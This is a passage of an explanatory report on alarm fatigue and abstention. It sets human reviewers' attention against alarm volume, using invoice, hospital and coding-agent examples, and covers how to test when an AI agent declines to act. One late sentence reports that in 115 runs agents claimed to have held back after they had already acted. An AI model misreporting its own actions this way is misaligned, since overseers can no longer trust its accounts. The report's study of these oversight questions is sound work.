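In this invented example, a novelty test stops 1% of routine invoices and 60% of novel ones. In a month with 9,980 routine invoices and 20 novel ones, it raises 12 true alarms and about 100 false ones. If the company loosens the threshold so that the test stops 5% of routine invoices and 85% of novel ones, the same month produces 17 true alarms and 499 false ones, and the share of alarms that are true drops from 11% to 3%.

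Most alarms are false at either setting because routine invoices outnumber novel ones by 499 to 1. For half its alarms to be true, a test that detects 12 novel invoices a month could stop only 12 routine ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.12%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that warning systems in general often give mostly false warnings, even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds.

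If reviewers recognised every true alarm, the looser threshold would catch five more novel invoices for about 404 more reviews. At $25 a review, that is about $2,000 per extra catch, which may well be worth it. But suppose reviewers recognise 60% of the true alarms when they get 112 alarms a month, and only 25% when they get 516. They then catch about seven novel invoices with the stricter threshold and four with the looser one. The looser threshold would catch more only if reviewers recognised more than 42% of its true alarms.

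### Where the best threshold lies

Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, $d(f)$ the share of novel invoices that the test detects at that rate, and $a(V)$ the share of true alarms that reviewers recognise when they receive $V$ alarms a month. The number of novel invoices caught is

$$S(f) = 20\,d(f)\,a(V), \qquad V = 9{,}980f + 20\,d(f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best threshold:

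$$\frac{d'(f)}{d(f)} = -\frac{a'(V)}{a(V)}\,V'(f).$$

The company should loosen the threshold as long as allowing slightly more false alarms increases detection by a larger proportion than it reduces attention to the alarms.

In the table's example, detection rises as a power of the false-alarm rate, and attention falls exponentially with the number of alarms. Both curves pass through the two settings above.

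| False-alarm rate | Alarms a month | Novel invoices detected | True alarms recognised | Novel invoices caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 28 | 8.5 | 72% | 6.1 |
| 0.5% | 60 | 10.3 | 67% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 112 | 12.0 | 60% | 7.2 |
| 2% | 214 | 13.9 | 48% | 6.7 |
| 5% | 516 | 17.0 | 25% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 1,018 | 19.7 | 8% | 1.7 |

The best false-alarm rate here is about 1%. A rate five times lower loses about one catch, while a rate five times higher loses three, so a company that is unsure of its reviewers would do better to err toward a lower rate. If reviewers could receive twice as many alarms before their attention fell by the same amount, the best rate would roughly double.

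Costs can enter the calculation too. Chow's rule assumes a constant cost per review, but here each extra alarm also makes reviewers slightly worse at handling all the others. If $p$ is the chance that an invoice is novel, $L$ the loss from missing a novel one, $c$ the cost of a review and $T$ the number of true alarms, the test should stop the invoice when

$$p\,a(V)\,L > c + L\,T\,|a'(V)|.$$

Suppose a missed novel invoice costs $5,000. Between the two original settings, each extra alarm lowers the recognition rate by about 0.087 percentage points on average. With 12 true alarms, that means about 0.01 fewer catches, or $52. This raises the full cost of an alarm from $25 to $77, so an alarm is worth raising only if the invoice's chance of being novel is above 2.6%. If extra alarms didn't reduce recognition, a chance above 0.8% would be enough. The 404 alarms added by the looser threshold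 have an average chance of 1.2%, so they would be worth raising only if reviewers did not tire.

The company can estimate most of these quantities from its records, but $a(V)$ is hard to estimate because an invoice that a reviewer wrongly approves looks just like a valid one.

### Alarms in intensive care

Much of the research on this problem comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a limit. The number of alarms reported depends heavily on what the researchers count. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Including silent text messages raised the total to 2.56 million alarms, or about 1,250 per bed per day. In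 eight units in Berlin, Sinno, Shay and colleagues found a median of 119 alarms per patient per day, excluding technical alarms such as those for disconnected sensors (*The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate*, 2022). The daily count for a single patient ranged from 1 to 9,438.

The share of false alarms varies just as much, partly because "false" can mean either that the monitor was wrong or that staff didn't need to act. Drew and colleagues had specialists check 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that the monitor had misread the rhythm in 88.8% of them. In a study at a children's hospital, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues found that 75.6% of intensive-care alarms described the patient's condition correctly, but only 12.9% required staff to act. About a quarter of those alarms were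 therefore false in the first sense, and about seven-eighths in the second. In a 2016 review of 24 studies, *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues found that the share of alarms requiring action in adult intensive care ranged from under 1% to 26%.

The invoice company faces the same ambiguity. The test may correctly stop an invoice that is unlike any other, but if the right action is to pay it, the reviewer has nothing to correct. A month of such alarms could wear down the reviewer's attention as much as a month of false alarms.

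The evidence is mixed on whether nurses respond more slowly after many useless alarms. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and timed how long they took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded in an unattended room. Nurses took longer when the same patient had set off more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were.

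A larger study led by Bonafide did adjust for other influences. It covered 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 called for action, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). It found no effect of recent useless alarms on response time. The median response took 10.4 minutes, but 1.2 minutes for alarms signalling a lethal heart rhythm. Nurses also responded about twice as fast to patients who had already had an alarm that needed intervention. Nurses seem to keep estimating which alarms matter rather than growing numb to alarms in general, and the researchers interpret the results the same way.

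This balance is hard to strike partly because researchers have no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that 16 measured it with questionnaires, while only six observed alarms or responses directly. A questionnaire can show that nurses feel worn out, but the company needs to know how many true alarms its reviewers miss.

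Laboratory results are clearer. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to all of them or none. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites a similar finding for nurses, who respond to about 10% of alarms if they believe 10% are real.

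This would be far worse for the invoice company than the invented rates. If reviewers took a random 11% of alarms seriously at the strict threshold and a random 3% at the loose one, they would catch 1.3 and 0.6 novel invoices respectively. The number caught is the square of the number of true alarms, divided by the total number of alarms. The looser threshold produces 42% more true alarms, so it would catch more novel invoices only if the total no more than doubled, but the total more than quadruples. Reviewers who can spot a promising alarm at a glance would do better, as the nurses seem to.

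### Approving what a coding agent does

The closest evidence on AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

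In a more informative, controlled experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request, though approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which checks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

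That decline is proportionally steeper than the hypothetical fall from 60% to 25%. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start. Attention was also poor before fatigue could build up, as testers let through five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The comparison also omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers had no projects of their own at risk. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate for an earlier version of the classifier than Anthropic had reported.

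### Limiting and ranking alarms

The most direct remedy is to cap the number of alarms. The company might allow five novelty alarms a working day, or about 100 a month, and raise them for the invoices with the highest novelty scores. Conformal p-values are too coarse for this ranking, because with 999 calibration invoices, about ten routine invoices a month would tie for the lowest possible value. A daily limit makes more sense than a monthly one if attention recovers overnight, as Zhang and colleagues assume in their simulations of tired experts. Their system learns to stay within its limits during training, when a penalty on deferral grows if the expert receives too many cases and a second penalty grows if the expert receives too few. These limits hold only on average, so a single session can still go over.

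An alarm budget based on normal months can fail badly in an abnormal one. If a takeover brings in 300 duplicate bills, a budget of 100 alarms leaves at least 200 of them unflagged, even if the test can recognise them all. The company should therefore withhold payment on invoices that exceed the threshold but get no alarm. If about 100 invoices exceed the threshold in a normal month, 400 are strong evidence that something has changed, so the company should also treat the overflow as a warning.

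Ranking alarms by score makes it possible to keep the looser threshold. The strict threshold would have raised only the 112 highest-scoring of the looser threshold's 516 alarms, and these include 12 of the 17 true alarms. If reviewers check these 112 first and recognise 60% of the true ones, they catch about seven novel invoices. If they then recognise 25% of the five true alarms among the rest, the expected total rises to about 8.5, better than either threshold without ranking. This works only if the many weak alarms don't distract reviewers from the strong ones. Fernandes and colleagues propose something similar for hospitals, a label showing nurses how likely an alarm is to be false, based on clues such as a weak sensor battery or a patient who has just moved. They tested it on four simulated patients, so its effect on real nurses is unknown.

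A second automated check can remove many false alarms before anyone sees them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first filter that wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check then reviewed only the flagged actions, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from just 52 dangerous actions.

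At the same rates, the first filter alone would give the invoice company about 19 true and 848 false alarms, and both together would give about 17 true and 40 false alarms. Given the attention curve in the table, reviewers would catch about two novel invoices with the first filter alone and about 11 with both, even though the second check discards some true alarms. A novelty test is unlikely to do this well, because Anthropic tuned its filter to kinds of mistakes it had already seen.

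The same system also interrupts users less by sending most refusals back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. It involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

### Batches and levels of severity

With batching, a reviewer answers one larger question instead of many small ones. Drew and colleagues found that patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, repeatedly set off alarms for a condition the staff already knew about. They recommend an alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops. The company could similarly group 300 unusual invoices from one supplier into a single alarm and ask the reviewer what has happened to that supplier.

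Some indirect evidence suggests that people look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different one, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. Batching also raises the stakes of each answer, since one careless click could release all 300 payments.

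Under the cost rule above, alarm thresholds should vary with severity, because a larger possible loss justifies an alarm at a lower chance of novelty. For $5 million invoices, the threshold is so low that a person should check every one. If 200 of the month's invoices are for more than $50,000, the company could accept a false-alarm rate of 10% on those and 0.8% on the rest, and still have only about 98 false alarms in total. Hospital monitors already separate alarms by severity. On those that Drew and colleagues studied, a crisis alarm gives three beeps repeatedly, a warning two, an advisory one, and a message is silent.

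The 1.2-minute response to lethal rhythms suggests that nurses notice the difference in severity. It is less certain whether rearranging the levels makes patients safer. Paine and colleagues found two studies in which hospitals had done this. Alarms fell in both, but each hospital had changed several other things at the same time. Only one study reported safety results, which showed no increase in harm. In a randomised trial of a simpler change, lowering the blood-oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen.

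Someone also has to maintain the alarm settings. In a simulation reported in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021), half of 30 intensive-care nurses failed to change a blood-pressure limit on the monitors they used at work. There is still little research on remedies of this kind. A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, found only nine eligible studies from 2021 to 2025.

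### Planting test cases

With any of these remedies, the company still has to measure how attentive its reviewers are. It can do this by planting fake novel invoices among the alarms and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as the vendor did with the dangerous command. The 12 true alarms in a normal month are too few for this, and nobody knows which of them the reviewers missed. If the reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted invoices, the company could be 95% confident that their true catch rate was between about 45% and 74%. That is precise enough to distinguish 60% from 25%. By repeating the test in months with different numbers of alarms, the company could estimate the curve $a(V)$ and use it to choose its threshold.

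Planted cases may also improve attention directly. Adding 50 planted cases to the strict threshold's 112 alarms raises the share worth catching from 11% to 38%, and people who match their response rate to that share would respond to more than three times as large a fraction of the alarms. The extra reviews cost $1,250 a month, and the added alarms could themselves be tiring. The company also has to make sure it can't accidentally pay a planted invoice.

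Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, especially if the same person writes them all, which would make the measured rate too high. Even convincing fakes only cover the kinds of invoice that somebody at the company could imagine, so reviewers who catch 60% of them might catch far fewer of the kinds that nobody has thought of.

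## Checking an abstention rule before relying on it

Planted invoices measure how alert the reviewers are. The company also has to check the agent, ideally before buying it. Suppose a vendor says its agent is "99% reliable" and asks for help when it needs to.

### What the claim promises

The buyer should first find out what the 99% measures. If it is the share of the agent's actions that are right, the selective risk is 1%. If it is set coverage and 40% of the lists have a single entry, up to 2.5% of the agent's actions could be wrong (1% divided by 40%). It could also be the share of routine invoices that a novelty test lets through, which doesn't measure how the test handles novel ones.

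Next, the buyer should ask which cases the figure averages over. A useful answer breaks the figure down by important group, such as foreign suppliers or invoices above $50,000, and includes the number of cases in each.

Most of these guarantees assume that the buyer's invoices are exchangeable with the calibration data. If the vendor calibrated the agent on other companies' invoices, that assumption is probably false, and the buyer should recalibrate the agent on its own invoices.

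Finally, abstaining only passes the decision on, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) points out. The paper recommends a fixed route for the cases that the agent declines, such as a cautious default, human review or a new measurement. The route also affects the error rate. If the agent gets 90 of 9,000 invoices wrong and reviewers get 50 of the other 1,000 wrong, the whole system has an error rate of 1.4%.

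### Risk at the threshold in use

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk against the answer rate for every possible threshold. ("Coverage" in this name means the answer rate.) For a study of video questions, Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked a model to state its confidence in each of 300 answers. These are four points on its curve:

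| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.63 | 263 | 87.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.71 | 191 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.92 | 52 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

The last figure comes from one error in 52 answers. At 95% confidence, the true error rate at that threshold could be as high as 8.8%.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. Franc and colleagues explain that this area is the average selective risk over evenly spaced answer rates, as if someone picked the answer rate at random. A company that needs its agent to handle 90% of invoices has little reason to care about the agent's risk at 10%.

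The worse agent can even score better on the average. Suppose two agents each rank ten invoices by confidence. Agent A makes one mistake, on the invoice it is most confident about, and Agent B makes five, on the five it is least confident about.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 1 | 5 |
| Area under the curve | 29% | 18% |
| Selective risk at a 50% answer rate | 20% | 0% |
| Selective risk at a 90% answer rate | 11% | 44% |

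Agent B has the better area but makes four times as many mistakes at a 90% answer rate. With $n$ cases, an error at position $r$ in the ranking adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{r+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

to the area. For ten cases, an error at the top adds 0.29 and one at the bottom adds 0.01.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues propose dividing the errors at each threshold by the number of all cases, not just those answered. An error's weight then falls steadily the lower it sits in the confidence ranking. On this measure, agent A scores 10% and agent B 15%, so A does better. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the new measure changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a system with lower accuracy and a worse ranking had done better on the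 usual area because its rival made a few very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

Even the improved measure would mislead a company that wants its agent to act on only half of its invoices, because agent B makes no mistakes at that rate. A buyer therefore needs the selective risk at the answer rate it plans to use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a simple example of such reporting, listing both the area and the risk at answer rates of 80% and 90%.

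### Building a test of novelty

A curve computed from ordinary invoices doesn't measure how the agent handles new kinds of invoice. To test that, the company can withhold a whole category from both training and calibration, such as all freight bills, all invoices from one subsidiary, or everything after a certain date, and then see what the finished agent does with it. It should then put that category back and repeat the test with another.

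The results might look like this:

| Withheld category | Invoices | Sent to a reviewer | Handled correctly | Handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight bills | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| One subsidiary | 60 | 12 | 45 | 3 |
| Duplicates after a takeover | 60 | 2 | 0 | 58 |

The average error rate of 34% is not representative of any of the three categories, so the tester should report each category's error rate separately. The test also has to include routine invoices, because an agent that sends everything to a reviewer would otherwise get a perfect score.

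Related cases must stay together when the data are split. Lawal and colleagues showed this with simulated jet engines, each measured many times. They calibrated ordinary conformal prediction intervals, the numerical version of prediction sets, on engines the model had not trained on. The intervals covered 96% of the values for new engines, against a target of 95%. When the calibration measurements came from the same engines as the training data, coverage of new engines fell to 90% overall and 78% in the worst group. These intervals were also about a quarter narrower, so they looked more precise. An invoice test should likewise keep all of a supplier's invoices on the same side of the split.

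A company that buys a language-model agent can't remove freight bills from the model's training data, and may not know whether the data contained any. But it can keep them out of the calibration data and the examples in the prompt. Newly written test cases also help. Liu and colleagues, whose agent tests appeared earlier in this report, built software that generates new tasks on demand, so a model can't have seen them in training.

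### What 60 cases can show

Suppose the agent misses none of the 60 freight bills. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

If an abstention rule has no misses in 60 cases, its miss rate could still be as high as about 5% at 95% confidence. One miss in 60 would raise that upper limit to 7.7%. With no misses, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 cases and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

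This covers only freight bills. For estimating how the agent handles new kinds of invoice in general, the 60 bills count as one kind. Suppose the company withholds three kinds and the agent catches all three. At 95% confidence, the agent could still miss up to 63% of new kinds, since $1 - 0.05^{1/3} = 0.63$. To lower that limit to 5%, the agent would have to catch all of 59 withheld kinds. Both limits depend on the withheld kinds being a random sample of those that will turn up later.

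### Videos with two thirds of the frames missing

Removing evidence is another way to create unfamiliar conditions. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, up to 18 frames from each video, then asked the same questions with only six. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and its average fell only from 0.83 to 0.80.

Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't recognise when it lacks evidence. But with no threshold, the missing frames raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so confidence needed to fall by only about four points. At a threshold of 0.71, the selective risk hardly changed (9.4% and 9.3%), but the model abstained more often, and its answer rate fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

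The average hides differences between types of question, though. There were 100 questions of each type, and at the same threshold the model made these errors:

| Type of question | Up to 18 frames | Six frames |
|---|---|---|
| Why or how something happened | 3 errors in 57 answers | 1 in 40 |
| The order of events | 9 in 53 | 3 in 40 |
| What is visible | 6 in 81 | 11 in 81 |

On questions about what is visible, the model answered just as often when given fewer frames but made nearly twice as many errors. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the increase.

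A second experiment, which used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, provides better evidence for Ortiz's conclusion. When the six frames all came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the chosen answer fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%. Ortiz suggests monitoring the input directly, for example by counting frames. The invoice company could similarly count missing fields.

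### Old concrete, hot days and a winter

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets under three levels of shift. In the mildest test, they split the data at random. In the second, the test cases came mostly from one end of a range, such as hotter days at a power plant, but still overlapped with the training data. In the hardest, the test conditions were new. For example, models trained to predict the strength of concrete up to 28 days old were tested on older concrete, and models calibrated on an air-quality sensor's readings from before December were tested on its winter readings.

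The table shows average coverage for four of the methods, with a target of 95%. The Gaussian process widens its intervals away from the training data, and the ensemble widens them when its five networks disagree.

| Method | Random split | Partial shift | Partial shift, worst group | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Ensemble of networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
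| Conformal with Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of cases answered |

In new conditions, the 11 methods that always give an interval covered between 40% and 75% of the true values. Some of the better results were of little use. On one dataset, for example, a Gaussian process covered every value, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of possible values.

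Weighted conformal prediction, the reweighting method described earlier, was the only method that could abstain, and it did so on 85% of cases in new conditions. Abstaining was usually the right response, but it didn't always make the remaining answers reliable. On older concrete, the method answered only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and covered just 67% of those it answered. It also sometimes abstained when conditions weren't new, declining 31% of cases in a small yacht dataset under a random split.

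The researchers also checked whether tuning on the old data helped. Settings that improved the intervals on that data tended to improve them under a random split or a partial shift too, but there was almost no such relation in new conditions (a rank correlation of 0.04). A vendor's good validation results are therefore weak evidence about novel cases. The study is limited to seven datasets, three of them from simulators.

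### Questions with no right answer to give

The standard test for language models is to ask them questions they should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. Others rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and additional training in reasoning reduced correct abstentions by 24% on average. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

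Kirichenko and colleagues tested models that are now old, but later work has found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models still tend to abstain less reliably than the versions without reasoning training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), models declined between 9% and 39% of 6,069 robot instructions, and GPT-5.4 declined fewer when it reasoned for longer.

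But a high abstention rate isn't enough. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 194 questions about Arctic research, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain. The second version resembles the invoice from the supplier with frozen assets.

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer missing |
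|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Most of Astra's abstentions in the second version would have happened even with the right answer available, so a test using only that version would have made its 74% abstention rate look like a fairly good ability to spot a missing answer. Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

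Astra's caution did help when the right answer was present. It answered 37% of those questions, and the published averages imply that about nine in ten of its answers were right, compared with about 58% for 5.6 Sol, which answered almost everything. Astra was good at declining questions it couldn't answer but poor at noticing when the right answer was missing. Wilcox and colleagues caution that they used language models to generate and check the questions, without expert review.

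The wording and the task also matter. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents analysed scientific data and could reply that the data were insufficient. Claude Opus 5.5 never gave this reply when it had the original data, but gave it in 59% of runs after the researchers withdrew the data.

For agents that act, a tester should also check the two error rates separately. In Liu and colleagues' paired tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same overall score, but Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have completed (90.5%, against 76.5% for Opus) and held back on fewer of the others (65.4%, against 79.0%). Scores also varied with the reason for stopping, from 28% when sources conflicted to 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool. In 115 runs, agents claimed to have held back when they had already acted or delivered the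 result, so the tester should check the log of actions as well as the agent's reply.

### Is withheld novelty really unforeseen?

All these tests are open to the objection that they cover only cases the tester thought to withhold, while the dangerous cases are the ones nobody foresees.

The best reply is that the tester can know the category as long as the agent doesn't. The company knows freight bills well, for example, but they are new to an agent built without them. If the agent pays them instead of abstaining, the company has learned that the agent can act confidently on things it has never seen. For this test to work, the designers must finish the rule before they learn what the tester withheld, or they could add a feature that recognises it. Someone outside the design team should therefore pick the categories.

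The tester can also split the data by date, without choosing what changes. In the air-quality test, Lawal and colleagues picked only the date, and the changes were those that came with winter. One conformal method covered 86–93% of values in each month from December to March, while all the methods they plotted covered 93–97% of earlier held-out readings. The supply-chain records from the pandemic and the images from new hospitals provided similar tests.

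This reply supports using failures as evidence more than it supports using successes. An agent that fails on withheld invoices has shown a weakness, but one that passes has shown only that it can handle those particular surprises. For example, it could send every freight bill to a reviewer because freight bills look unusual, and still pay every duplicate invoice.
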